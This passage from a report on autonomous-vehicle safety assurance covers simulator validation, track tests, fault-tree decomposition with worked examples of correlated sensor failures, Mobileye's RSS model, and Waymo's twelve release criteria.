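Waymo runs its software and the model through the same conflicts and compares their rates of collisions and of collisions that cause injury. The company can make the criterion stricter by lowering a, much like choosing a quicker percentile of human drivers. If a fell to 0.3 seconds in the example, the model would start braking 2.7 metres earlier at 30 mph. A reviewer who reads that a car did better than NIEON therefore needs to know which value of a the company chose and why.

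In a 2022 follow-up to the study of fatal crashes, Waymo compared its software with NIEON in a smaller set of the Chandler crashes. The software avoided 75 per cent of them and NIEON avoided 62.5 per cent. The estimated risk of serious injury fell by 93 per cent with the software and 84 per cent with NIEON. These results suggest that most of the benefit came from paying attention and that the software added some further benefit. However, the difference in crashes avoided was only one in eight, and Waymo tested its own software in its own simulator.

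Waymo's collision avoidance tests cover only conflicts that another road user starts. A car that responds well to these conflicts but often pulls out in front of people could pass every test, so the company needs other tests for conflicts that its own car starts.

### Can the company trust its simulator?

A small error in a simulator can produce a pass where the real vehicle would crash. A simulated taxi that brakes from 30 mph at 6 m/s² stops in 15.0 metres. If the real taxi brakes at only 5.5 m/s², it needs 16.3 metres. If the simulated taxi stops a metre short of a pedestrian, the real one would hit that pedestrian at about 4 mph. To find such errors, engineers repeat a track test in the simulator and compare the car's position, speed and moment of braking. If the stopping distances differ by up to 1.4 metres, the company can count every simulated miss of less than 1.4 metres as a collision.

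Sensors are harder to simulate than brakes, so many simulations skip them and give the driving software a list of the objects around the car. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, allows virtual tests of crash avoidance to assume "perfect perception". This assumption is reasonable for checking how a car brakes and steers around something it has detected, but tests that rely on it can't show whether a self-driving taxi would mistake a person carrying a mattress for a parked object.

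Engineers can instead generate artificial camera images and laser scans, or keep the list of objects and add errors to it. The second method takes less work, but the errors must last as long as they would in reality. If a camera misses a pedestrian in 10 per cent of frames and each miss is independent, the chance of five misses in a row is 1 in 100,000. If the camera misses the pedestrian because of a dark coat against a dark wall, it will probably miss them in the next four frames too, and the chance of five misses in a row could be close to 10 per cent.

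The other road users in a simulation also have to behave realistically. In open-loop testing, they follow a recording whatever the taxi does. If the taxi brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the vehicle behind may drive into it, although a real driver would have slowed down. In closed-loop testing, they respond to the taxi, but the result depends on a model of how people drive. If the model's drivers always make room, a taxi that forces its way into traffic will look safe. The company can check the model against recordings, for example by comparing how often drivers give way to a merging car in each.

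The European Commission's 2022 regulation turns checks like these into conditions for using simulation as evidence. A manufacturer has to document five things: how it manages versions of the simulator, the skills of the people who use it, the simulator's assumptions and limits, the origin of its data, and the results of its technical checks. The technical checks follow a sequence:

- Engineers look for faults in the simulator's code and estimate its numerical errors.
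- They vary the inputs slightly to find out which ones affect the results most.
- They compare the simulator with the real world, using measures such as detection rates, speeds and time to collision.
- They estimate the uncertainty in the inputs, parameters and structure of the models, calculate how much uncertainty this produces in the results, and add safety margins to match.

In the last step, the manufacturer should distinguish uncertainty due to chance, such as where a pedestrian steps out, from uncertainty due to ignorance, such as how slippery the road is. More data can reduce only the second kind. If a model has a random element, engineers must also be able to repeat a run exactly so that an assessor can examine a particular crash.

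The regulation sets no tolerance for how closely a simulator must match reality, so the manufacturer proposes one and justifies it for the purpose of the test. This is sensible, since tests of lane-keeping and emergency braking need different kinds of accuracy, but the assessor must then judge whether the justification is good enough. As a safeguard, the assessing authority may run its own physical tests, and it must not approve a vehicle on simulation alone.

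The UN rules take a similar approach. According to the law firm Sidley, writing in March 2026, the draft would require manufacturers to show that their simulators are credible and that they understand the simulators' limits, and authorities could demand more tests. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by Foretellix, which sells testing software, quotes a provision that has assessors consider the "combined coverage of the testing results from all pillars", meaning simulation, track and road. A gap in one kind of test is acceptable if another kind fills it. Assessors may also want to run their own scenarios to confirm a manufacturer's claims. The European Commission's *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026) would allow these tests to be virtual if they stay within what the simulator can represent.

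Regulators are now considering whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other vehicle rules. UNECE's *Introduction of Virtual Testing* records that most participants at a May 2026 workshop wanted to build on the text of the automated driving regulation. GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the workshop feedback lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the unsettled issues. A number would help an assessor most on these points.

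### Simulators that learn from recordings

A learned world model is a neural network that generates what a car's sensors would register next, given what the car does. It learns streets and the rules of motion from recordings, whereas engineers must build and write these for a conventional simulator. In February 2026, Waymo introduced a world model based on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. It generates matching camera and laser data, and engineers can change the weather with a written instruction or send the car along a different path from the one it drove.

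World models could help with two of the problems above. They can produce realistic images of fog or glare without anyone modelling how light scatters, and they can show a recorded street from positions the recording car never reached. A company could therefore replay a near miss with new software that steers differently, and still give the software convincing sensor data.

But a convincing image can still misrepresent how a car would move. A network trained on few skids may generate a car that stops too quickly, and engineers can't check the road's friction in the code because no line sets it. Also, if the company trains both the taxi and the world model on the same recordings, an event missing from those recordings will be missing from both. The taxi will then do well in simulation because the simulation leaves out events the taxi can't handle.

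The company can test a world model by giving the taxi's software real recordings and generated versions of the same scenes, then comparing its mistakes. It should compare failures rather than successes, because similar success rates can hide a large difference in failures. Software that detects 97 per cent of pedestrians in real fog and 99 per cent in generated fog misses three times as many in real fog. A world model can generate fog on request, but the company still needs weather records to find out how often its taxis will drive in fog, and so how much weight to give those tests.

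### Are simulators least reliable where they matter most?

All of these checks work best on common events, because the company has real data on those. It has almost none on crashes, which its safety claim depends on. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) notes that a model that predicts crashes may do well on aggregate measures and still fail to capture the rare extremes. For example, the simulator for the Leeds junctions in an earlier section produced realistic near misses but unrealistic crashes.

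More runs can't answer this objection. After a million runs, the random error in the company's figure of 0.43 might be tiny, but if the simulator understates every crash probability by a factor of three, the true figure is 1.29. Road driving would reveal such an error only slowly, because injury crashes are rare.

One reply is to check the simulator's predictions of more common events. *Simulating the Unseen* argues that dangerous near misses provide much of the information that crash records lack. If the simulator predicts that the time to collision will fall below 1.5 seconds in 200 encounters per million miles, the company should see about 600 such encounters in 3 million miles, and an error of 15 per cent would be obvious. A wrong prediction would reveal a fault in the simulator, but a correct one would be weaker evidence that the simulator is sound, because the last second before a crash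 may involve behaviour that near misses don't, such as a driver panicking or a tyre losing grip.

The company can also check the parts of a rare event separately. It may never have recorded a child running into the road in heavy rain at dusk, but it can measure braking on a wet track, test the cameras on a child-sized dummy in artificial rain, and time how quickly children run. The simulator then only has to model correctly how these combine. This approach works well for physical processes such as braking but less well for perception, where rain and darkness together may cause errors that neither causes alone.

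The company doesn't need an accurate crash rate to decide between two versions of the software. It can run both through the same scenarios, and many of the simulator's errors will affect them equally. For example, if the simulated brakes are too good, both versions will benefit. The comparison therefore supports a claim that the new version is no worse than the old one, unless the update changes how much the taxi relies on something the simulator gets wrong. If the new version relies more on the camera, and the simulator leaves out glare, the comparison will unfairly favour the new version.

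Together, these replies justify using simulation to find faults, compare versions and estimate how risk is distributed among scenarios. They give much less support to a crash rate based on simulation alone. A company that uses such a rate in its safety case should give a range wide enough to cover the simulator's possible errors, and should state the simulator's predictions before launch so that later driving can show whether they were wrong.

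### What track tests add

On a track, the real software runs on the real computer with real sensors, brakes and tyres, so the doubts about simulated sensors and friction don't apply. Engineers can still stage events that would be unacceptable on a public road, such as sending a dummy into the taxi's path or disconnecting a camera at speed.

The tests in the European Commission's regulation are a good example of such a programme. The car has to respond to pedestrian dummies, to cyclist dummies crossing at 15 km/h, and to a vehicle ahead that brakes at 6 m/s² or more until it stops. Tests in which another vehicle cuts in must cover both avoidable and unavoidable collisions. Other tests check for excessive caution, because unnecessary braking endangers the traffic behind. The car must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it could safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch.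 The authority chooses the combinations of speed, position and target, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune its car to a known test.

Track tests are too slow to measure small probabilities. If the taxi stops for the dummy in 20 runs out of 20, the company can say with 95 per cent confidence only that it would fail in at most 14 per cent of such encounters. To support the figure of 1 in 100 in the table above, it would need about 300 runs without a failure, all with realistic variations in speed, distance and light. A few dozen runs are better used to check the simulator at well-chosen points, so that the simulator can cover the variations between them. Engineers can also combine the two by driving a real car on an empty track while a computer feeds simulated traffic to its software, as Feng and colleagues did. This tests the car's real movements but not how well its sensors detect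 other vehicles.

Tests with dummies on closed roads are also unrealistic in some ways. A dummy on a moving platform doesn't hesitate, make eye contact or turn back, and its surface may reflect radar differently from a person. Guidance from the University of York says that simulation is good at showing that a car copes with known causes of trouble, but less good at showing that it will cope with unknown ones. It concludes that some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary, both on tracks and on open roads. Track tests partly share simulation's weakness, because engineers have to think of an event before they can stage it. If they have never thought of someone carrying a mattress across the street, they will probably discover it while driving on the road, and can only then add it to the simulator and the track.

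## How do component test results become a claim about the whole vehicle?

If a fleet injures one pedestrian in several million miles, its developer has too few injuries to estimate the crash rate directly. But the fleet's cameras have to detect pedestrians thousands of times a day, and they fail often enough for engineers to measure the failure rate. Developers therefore break a rare crash down into more common events, measure the rate of each, and calculate the crash rate from the results. This can cut testing a hundredfold or more, but only under assumptions about how the events are related.

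### A small fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that traces an accident down to the failures that could cause it. Branches meet at AND gates, where all the events below must happen to cause the one above, or at OR gates, where any one of them is enough.

The robotaxi company's limit for crashes that injure pedestrians is 0.3 per million miles. In its simulations, pedestrians who step out from behind vans account for 0.18, which leaves 0.12 for pedestrians in plain view. Each taxi has two sensing channels, and either can make it brake. One uses cameras, and the other uses radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The taxi hits a pedestrian in plain view if the person walks into its path AND the taxi fails to stop. It fails to stop if both channels miss the person, OR the software brakes too late, OR the brakes are too weak. All the rates below are invented.

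| Event | Source of the figure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras miss the pedestrian | Labelled recordings | 1,000 per million encounters |
| Radar and lidar miss the pedestrian | Labelled recordings | 1,000 per million encounters |
| Both channels miss | AND: multiply | 1 per million encounters |
| Software brakes too late | Simulation | 8 per million encounters |
| Brakes are too weak | Supplier's bench tests | 2 per million encounters |
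| Taxi fails to stop | OR: add | 11 per million encounters |
| Pedestrian walks into the taxi's path | Road records | 10,000 per million miles |
| Taxi hits the pedestrian | AND: multiply | 0.11 per million miles |

The result is just within the allowance of 0.12. The exact formula for an OR gate, as given in Edge Case Research's *Quantitative fault tree analysis (qFTA) for autonomous systems* (2024), is

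P = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃)…

but for probabilities this small, adding gives almost the same answer.

The company would need about 3 million encounters without a double miss, or 300 million miles of driving, to directly support a rate of 1 double miss per million encounters. Supporting a rate of 1 miss per 1,000 encounters for a single channel takes only 3,000 encounters without a miss, or 300,000 miles.

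Adding failure probabilities never understates the chance that at least one failure happens, even if the failures are related. But multiplying them can understate the chance that related failures happen together. If radar and lidar miss exactly the same pedestrians as the cameras, both channels miss 1 person in 1,000, and the taxis hit about 10 pedestrians per million miles instead of 0.11.

### When both channels fail together

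Suppose that 1 per cent of each channel's misses have a cause that blinds both, such as mud across the front of the car, and that the rest are independent. The chance that both miss is then

0.01 × 0.001 + (0.99 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000011

or 1.1 in 100,000, eleven times worse than 1 in a million. The taxis now hit 0.21 pedestrians per million miles, and the company fails to meet its limit. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) describes the same problem in terms of the correlation ρ between the failures of two neural networks. If each fails with probability p, both fail with probability p² + ρp(1 − p), so a correlation of only 0.01 is enough to make the result eleven times worse.

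Channels can also fail together without sharing a fault. Suppose 1 per cent of encounters happen at night in heavy rain, where each channel misses 5 per cent of pedestrians, and each misses 0.05 per cent the rest of the time. Each channel still misses about 1 in 1,000 overall, and multiplying those overall rates suggests that both miss the same pedestrian about once per million. If the channels fail independently within each condition, the true figure is about 25 per million, nearly all on rainy nights. The company can avoid this error by multiplying the rates within each condition and then averaging the results, weighted by how often each condition occurs. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2021), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, expect the remaining errors of cameras and lidar to be at most weakly dependent once the analysis accounts for the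 weather and the layout of the scene.

Engineers look for common causes of failure by listing everything the channels share, such as power, clocks, computers, maps and training data. They can then test whether both channels fail when the power is cut or the sensors are sprayed on a test track. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains why a list of weather conditions is not enough. Low sun may blind a camera but leave the radar working, while a software fault can freeze or delay sensor data before the car combines it. Outside disturbances can also combine with a worn or displaced sensor to produce errors that look like ordinary clutter.

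To measure the overlap, the company needs recordings of both channels in the same encounters. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes a score for this, equal to 1 minus the average proportion of inferences per image that all the detectors get wrong. The company's limit allows about 2 double misses per million encounters, or 1 in every 500 camera misses. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the overlap is this small, it needs about 1,500 camera misses with no double misses among them. That takes 1.5 million encounters, or 150 million miles, the same amount of data it would need to show directly that double misses are this rare. Recordings from human-driven cars with the same sensors can supply some of it. Otherwise, the claim of independence rests mainly on engineering judgement.

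According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO 26262 lets a developer lower the integrity level required of redundant channels only if each channel meets the original safety requirement by itself. A channel that misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 would not meet a requirement of at most a few misses in a million.

### Why average accuracy is poor evidence

Weast (2020) asks in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* whether a sensor has failed if it correctly identifies an object in 59 out of 60 frames, and argues that only errors that could lead to a crash should count. By that standard, the answer depends on which frames the sensor misses. A self-driving taxi whose sensor loses every pedestrian for one frame in 60 will notice all of them in time, but one whose sensor never detects one pedestrian in 60 may hit that person, even though average accuracy is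 98.3 per cent in both cases.

*The missing link* (2021) builds a safety argument for perception around sequences of errors. For example, a car that repeatedly misjudges an oncoming vehicle's position may therefore misjudge its speed and turn left in front of it. Engineers test the detector one frame at a time, so the argument also needs a formula that uses the probabilities of single-frame errors to calculate an upper bound on the probability of a dangerous sequence.

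Averages also hide errors that cluster in certain people. Suppose the misses in the rain example cluster among wheelchair users, who make up 1 per cent of pedestrians, instead of on rainy nights. Each channel still misses 1 person in 1,000 on average, but it is 100 times as likely to miss a wheelchair user as to miss anyone else. A test set of 3,000 randomly chosen pedestrians would include only about 30 wheelchair users, and the company would have a 21 per cent chance of seeing no misses among them.

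Vaicenavicius and colleagues show how to calculate a crash rate without assuming that errors in successive frames are independent. They consider a car that drives at constant speed along a straight road and brakes if it detects a stationary object ahead. The number of collisions is the number of objects it meets multiplied by the chance that it fails to brake in time. As with simulated cameras, the chance of missing an object in every frame is tiny if errors are independent, but in the worst case, where each miss persists, it equals the miss rate for a single frame. Vaicenavicius and colleagues use the worst case to argue that a car is safe, and assume independence, which favours the car, to argue that it is unsafe.

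In one example, the target is less than one collision per million kilometres, with 90 per cent confidence. The developer can meet it by showing that the car encounters fewer than one object per 1,000 kilometres and fails to detect fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them. The two claims share the permitted 10 per cent chance of error. If both true rates are half these limits, 15,922 perception samples and about 26,500 kilometres of road records give each test an 80 per cent chance of success. Showing that the car meets the target by driving alone would take at least 2.3 million kilometres without a collision. The example is not presented as realistic, and it treats unnecessary braking as harmless and leaves out moving objects. If engineers do not understand how a system works, brute-force testing may be the only way to find a rare combination of conditions that makes it fail.

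### Claims about machine-learned components

Software gives the same output whenever it receives the same input in the same state, so its failure probability describes how often it will receive an input on the road that it gets wrong. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE show what a claim about this probability has to include in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*.

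Kläs and colleagues use the example of software that recognises stop signs in Germany. Tests must show, with 99.99 per cent confidence, that it misses a sign without warning the rest of the car in at most 0.2 per cent of cases. If the test data are perfect and nobody uses the software outside Germany, it passes with fewer than 149 misses in 100,000 images. The table shows how the permitted failure rate changes as they add more realistic assumptions one by one.

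| Added assumption | Highest failure rate the tests may support |
|---|---|
| Perfect data, use only in Germany | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of use is outside the intended scope, where every output may be wrong | 0.15% |
| A monitor catches at least 30% of failures | 0.21% |
| Satellite positioning catches about half of the use outside the scope | 0.25% |
| 0.1% of the test images have wrong labels | 0.15% |

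If a human labeller overlooks the same faded sign as the software, the test records a miss as a success. Allowing for such labelling errors cuts the permitted number of misses from 149 to 64 in the simple case without monitors.

Some figures are much easier to support than others. A developer can measure how often satellite positioning detects a border crossing, but nobody has a representative sample of everything that might fall outside the intended scope. Kläs and colleagues therefore recommend general detectors of unfamiliar inputs as a last line of defence, but doubt that developers should assign these detectors a number in the safety argument. They also leave the effects of unrepresentative data for later work. This gap is serious because 100,000 images of 2,000 signs contain much less information than images of 100,000 different signs.

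Edge Case Research replaces the single failure rate of each software component with a histogram of the times between its failures. A computer repeatedly draws values from the histograms and passes them up the fault tree to estimate the range of possible crash rates. If the company draws each component's value separately, it again assumes that the components fail independently, so it needs to draw values from the same conditions together.

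The company can also check the method's predictions in service. The pedestrian tree predicts 10 camera misses per million miles in encounters where someone walks into the taxi's path. If the company finds 30, the tree is wrong, and the company can learn this before anyone is hurt. Edge Case Research compares predicted and observed histograms using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution differs from another, but it has no rule for how large a difference is safe. It also acknowledges that a tree may omit causes nobody has thought of.

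### Mobileye's division between proof and statistics

Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, uses decomposition to avoid most statistical testing. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) set a goal of one fatal accident per 10⁹ hours, which would take about 30 billion miles of driving to demonstrate. The paper proposed proving mathematically that the car's decisions are safe and using statistics mainly for errors in perception.

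The proof uses a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The rules define a safe distance from other road users, a dangerous situation in which the car no longer has that distance, and a proper response, such as braking, that the car must then make. For a car following another, the safe distance is

d = vρ + ½αρ² + (v + αρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

where v is the speed of the car behind, u is the speed of the car in front, ρ is the response time, α is the most the car behind might accelerate during that time, b is the braking it can guarantee, and B is the hardest braking it expects from the car in front. With both cars at 30 mph, ρ = 0.5 seconds, α = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the safe distance is 13 metres. If every road user follows the rules, no collisions happen. If others break them, the car may still crash, but under the rules it will not be to blame. Mobileye therefore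 sets a target of "zero events" for driving decisions.

The guarantee depends on the numbers in the formula. If a wet road cuts the following car's braking to 4 m/s² and the car ahead has better tyres, the safe distance rises to about 22 metres. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) finds that such variation makes it hard to guarantee safety without making the car too cautious to be useful. A developer with a correct proof therefore still needs evidence about friction, tyres and other drivers.

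Avoiding blame is also a weaker goal than avoiding injury. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow a car to assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle will not cut into its path. In the robotaxi company's simulations, pedestrians who do this account for 0.18 injury crashes per million miles. In Weast's later description of RSS, the car must assume a reasonable maximum speed for hidden pedestrians, which would slow it down near parked vans, but someone still has to choose that maximum. Mobileye wants regulators to help set such limits. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) also requires the overall failure rate to be no higher than that of human drivers.

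For perception, the 2017 paper proposes three subsystems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. A car that brakes whenever any one of the three detects a danger would rarely miss one, but Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* (2025) reports that this would also triple the rate of unnecessary braking. With a majority vote, the car misses a danger or brakes unnecessarily only if at least two subsystems are wrong. Some outputs, such as the position of a lane, don't allow a simple vote. For these, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz's *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility* describes a primary system, a guardian that checks its output, and a fallback that the car uses if the guardian rejects that output. This design also fails only if at least two of the three are wrong.

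If each subsystem makes each kind of error with probability at most p, the chance that the vote is wrong is at most 6cp², where any two subsystems fail together at most c times as often as they would if they were independent. With p = 10⁻⁵ per hour and c = 1, the limit is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the goal and takes roughly 10⁵ hours of test data to show instead of 10⁹. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* makes a similar claim for two channels, that tens of thousands of hours of data can replace hundreds of millions.

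But c is unlikely to stay small as the subsystems improve. If 1 per cent of failures share a cause, c is about 11 when p is 1 in 1,000 but about 1,000 when p is 1 in 100,000. The limit then becomes 6 × 10⁻⁷, or 600 times the goal. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that c is small because metal objects confuse radar but not cameras, and fog makes cameras miss objects but makes lidar report objects that aren't there. These are good reasons to expect fewer shared failures, but they don't show that fewer than 1 in 100,000 are shared, as a c near 1 requires.

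Weast multiplies the failure rates of two channels that each fail once in 10⁴ hours to get one joint failure in 10⁸ hours. This treats two failures in the same hour as simultaneous. If the calculation used minutes, the time between joint failures would be 60 times longer, so a developer has to state how long a failure lasts or count failures per encounter. Two of his comparisons are also wrong. Ten million hours at 30 mph is 300 million miles, not 30 billion, and 10⁸ hours between failures is 2,000 times his human figure of 50,000 hours, not 10,000 times.

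### What remains when one network does the driving?

The fault tree above assumes that the car has separate parts for detecting pedestrians and deciding when to brake. An end-to-end system replaces them with a single learned module, as *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) explains. If the car fails to brake, engineers may not be able to tell whether it missed the pedestrian or detected the pedestrian but misjudged the distance. A developer can also train the network to report the objects it detects, but a correct report doesn't prove that the network used that information to steer.

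The company can still multiply how often the car encounters a situation by how often it crashes in that situation. But the company has to measure the crash rate for the whole driving system, and retraining may change that rate in every situation at once. With separate modules, a new planner would not change the cameras' miss rate.

Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz argue that end-to-end training also weakens redundancy. In their mathematical example, three sensors have independent errors. Training a separate system for each sensor and taking a majority vote reduces the error from ε to the order of ε², while a single network trained on all three remains at ε for a long time because it relies on the sensors that are easiest to learn from. They add that a network trained to imitate people will reproduce common mistakes, such as rolling through stop signs, over rare correct behaviour. Their company,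 Mobileye, sells the alternative. The example also doesn't show how large the effect is in a commercial system.

Evidence on the other side comes mostly from benchmarks. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review, finds real improvements in test scores but few formal guarantees, and concludes that practical systems will probably need monitors that check or limit the network's plans. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) adapts a scheme from manufacturing quality control to divide the safety argument for a car driven by an end-to-end network into smaller claims, each with evidence and possible reasons to doubt it. This can expose gaps in how the developer trained and tested the network, but it doesn't produce failure rates that the developer can multiply together.

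A monitor restores an AND gate, because the car crashes only if the network makes a dangerous plan and the monitor fails to stop it. An early example, *SafetyNet* (2021), put a rule-based layer around a learned planner and cut simulated collisions by 95 per cent, but overly passive driving rose by 29.5 per cent. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) also adds a separate perception path without AI, so that the backup doesn't depend on the same learned models.

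That separation affects how the failure rates combine. Suppose the network makes a dangerous plan in 1 in 10,000 encounters and the monitor misses 1 in 100 dangerous plans in a general test. Multiplying these rates gives 1 crash in a million encounters. But if a fifth of the dangerous plans happen because the cameras missed a pedestrian, and the monitor uses the same cameras, it will miss nearly all of those plans, and the true rate will be about 1 in 50,000. The company therefore has to test the monitor on the network's mistakes, which become harder to collect as the network improves.

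## How do developers combine the evidence and decide to release?

Road miles, simulations, track tests and failure analyses each cover part of the risk, and someone at the company has to decide whether its vehicles may drive without a human. The fullest public account of such a decision comes from Waymo. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria that the company applies to each release candidate, which is a specific combination of software, hardware and vehicle that it wants to use for a particular service.

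### The twelve criteria

| Criterion | What Waymo assesses | Against what | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| System safety | Likelihood and worst plausible harm of each cause of a hazard | Risk targets | Mixed |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do | Risk levels, for example in a matrix | Mostly qualitative |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement passes its tests | A measurable pass mark for each test | Mostly numerical |
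| Collision avoidance testing | Crashes and injuries in conflicts that others start | A model of a human driver | Numerical |
| Predicted collision risk | Crashes per million miles, by severity | An adjusted human crash rate | Mostly numerical |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, strandings and slow driving | Target rates | Numerical |
| Rules of the road | Scores in test scenarios, rates of violations | Minimum scores and target rates | Numerical, plus a review of sample events |
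| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Targets that depend on the context | Qualitative, drawing on numbers |
| High severity | Coverage of and performance in scenarios that could badly injure someone | Minimum coverage and driving requirements | Mixed |
| Conservative severity estimates | Worst plausible harm from each bug | A decision on every bug in scope | Mixed |
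| Risk management | Likelihood and severity of each remaining risk | A "very low" risk level and deadlines | Mixed |
| Field safety | New hazards that appear in service | The need for immediate action | Mostly qualitative |

The first three criteria concern the engineering behind the vehicle. For system safety, engineers list what could cause each hazard, including malfunctions, gaps in the specification and foreseeable misuse. They estimate the risk from each cause without safeguards, then add safeguards wherever that risk exceeds a target. For cybersecurity, they rate how hard an attack would be and how much damage it would do. If they know enough about possible attackers, they may also estimate how likely an attempt is. Crash statistics help little with cybersecurity, because a million miles without an attack are poor evidence that nobody will attempt one in the future.

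A requirement that fails verification doesn't automatically stop a release. Waymo assesses the risk of leaving the requirement unmet and, if that risk is above "very low", tracks it under the risk management criterion.

In collision avoidance testing, Waymo compares its software with a reference driver such as NIEON, the attentive human model described earlier. It sorts the scenarios into groups, each with its own minimum score. The software's score in a group rises when it does better than the model and falls when it does worse. The software can therefore score well in a group even if an attentive human would have done better in some of the scenarios. For example, it would score better than the model overall if it beat the model in 20 scenarios out of 100, matched it in 70 and did worse in 10.

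Predicted collision risk is the criterion closest to the robotaxi company's claim of at most 1 injury crash per million miles. To estimate it, Waymo combines real collisions, near collisions and counterfactual simulations from testing and from earlier releases in service. Reviewers consider how confident they can be in the difference between the predicted rate and the human rate, whether the new release does worse than older ones, and how the cars behave in particular types of encounter. Someone also has to judge whether the older releases drive enough like the new one for their miles to count as evidence about it.

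The criterion for impeded progress counterbalances these two, because a developer could otherwise reduce predicted crashes by making the car stop in any uncertain situation. Waymo sets target rates for stops near fast roads, delays to other vehicles, and trips that end with staff fetching the car. It also estimates how much these events add to the crash rate.

Waymo first has to turn each traffic law into something it can test. It then sets minimum scores for groups of scenarios and, for the rules it considers most important, target rates on the road. Reviewers also have to look separately at vulnerable road users such as pedestrians, using notable events from all the other criteria. This partly answers Koopman's objection that a good average can hide extra risk to pedestrians. However, the reviewers' conclusion is qualitative, and a developer could call an increase in pedestrian injuries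 acceptable without breaking any stated rule.

The high-severity assessment includes an estimate of what testers have missed. One measure is how often they discover new scenarios that could cause serious injury. A drop from 40 in one year to 10 in the next and 2 in the third would suggest that few are left, although the number would also fall if the testers kept searching in the same places.

The last three criteria cover problems that Waymo has already found or will find in service. For each bug, engineers assume the worst plausible harm and look for the root cause. Risks that stay above "very low" after mitigation become "escalated issues", which have deadlines and need individual approval. The field safety team watches the fleet after launch and can suspend all or part of the service.

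### One release, from report to approval

Suppose a new release is meant to let Waymo's cars drive in denser fog. Each of the company's methods has an owner, a specialist responsible for how it works. Before the review, the owners recommend targets for the release. A steering committee of senior technical and managerial staff turns these into formal guidance, and the Safety Board, which is accountable for the whole process, approves or changes it. In principle, setting the targets in advance stops anyone from lowering them after seeing a disappointing result.

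When the release is ready for review, each owner writes a report and presents the findings in person. The steering committee considers the reports and drafts a recommendation, and the Safety Board makes the decision. Separate reviews check that staff can support the new service and respond to incidents. The reviewers also see measurements that don't count as formal criteria, including a "hillclimbing report" on whether the software is improving in the intended direction. New criteria usually start as informal measurements and enter the formal review only after they have matured.

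The board decides whether and how to release the software. Favarò and colleagues describe four ways to control the remaining risk at this stage. The board can leave the denser fog out of the ODD, roll the release out gradually, cap the fleet's total mileage, or change how it divides the permitted miles among cities.

The last two options can be illustrated with the robotaxi company's two cities. In the example from an earlier section, its taxis have 0.85 injury crashes per million miles in the first city and 1.9 in the second, where it rains more. If the company judged its fleet as a whole, it could drive up to a seventh of its miles in the second city and still average 1:

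(6/7) × 0.85 + (1/7) × 1.9 = 1.0

With a cap of 5 million miles, the company would expect about 5 injury crashes, 1.4 of them in the second city. The cap and the split don't make any single trip there safer, and the rate is still nearly twice what the company claims. A company that uses mileage to control risk therefore also needs a limit for each city.

None of the twelve criteria has formal priority over the others. Favarò and colleagues write that a single failing indicator seldom establishes an unreasonable risk, although single events have blocked an entire deployment or restricted an active one. In their 2023 paper, they were stricter about targets and said that missing them would delay approval and trigger immediate action. The two statements are compatible if the board can approve a release after considering a missed target, but neither paper gives a rule for when it may do so.

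### What the safety case is for

Waymo approves releases through the methods, principles and committees that it calls its safety framework, rather than by completing a safety case for each release. In its safety case, Waymo argues that if staff apply this framework consistently and rigorously, the approved releases will be free of unreasonable risk. The safety case therefore supports a series of release decisions, including ones about software that nobody has written yet.

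The 2023 paper describes how Waymo builds this argument. Each acceptance criterion has two sub-claims, one that the criterion is reasonable and one that the method provides credible evidence that the system meets it. Waymo writes the supporting arguments in ordinary language, in tables instead of diagrams. Each entry links to internal evidence and has columns for limitations and counter-arguments.

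If the robotaxi company used this format for its collision avoidance tests, it might argue that matching an attentive human is a reasonable criterion because attentive people avoid most avoidable crashes. It would record under limitations that the tests leave out conflicts the taxi starts. It would also name an alternative under counter-arguments, such as comparing the taxi with an average driver, and explain why it rejected that alternative.

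Waymo also checks whether the criteria, taken together, are broad enough. Favarò and colleagues map each method for assessing driving behaviour along five dimensions: how severe the possible harm is, who started the conflict, which capability the method tests, whether the system is working normally or has a fault, and whether the result concerns single events or a rate. Collision avoidance testing, for example, covers conflicts that others start while the car is working normally. If no other method covered a car that starts a conflict after losing a sensor, the map would show the gap.

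Certified safety experts write the safety case, and they did not develop or run the methods it describes. The methods' owners then check that it describes their work correctly, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. This separates the writers from the people whose work they assess, but not from the company. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that a well-made argument does not mean the automated driving system is good.

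### Why Waymo doesn't add up the risks

The robotaxi company reached its limit of 1 injury crash per million miles by adding the rates for three groups of crashes. Favarò and colleagues write that a fully quantitative total covering every source of harm "is not currently achievable". At Waymo, the committee and the board instead weigh the results qualitatively.

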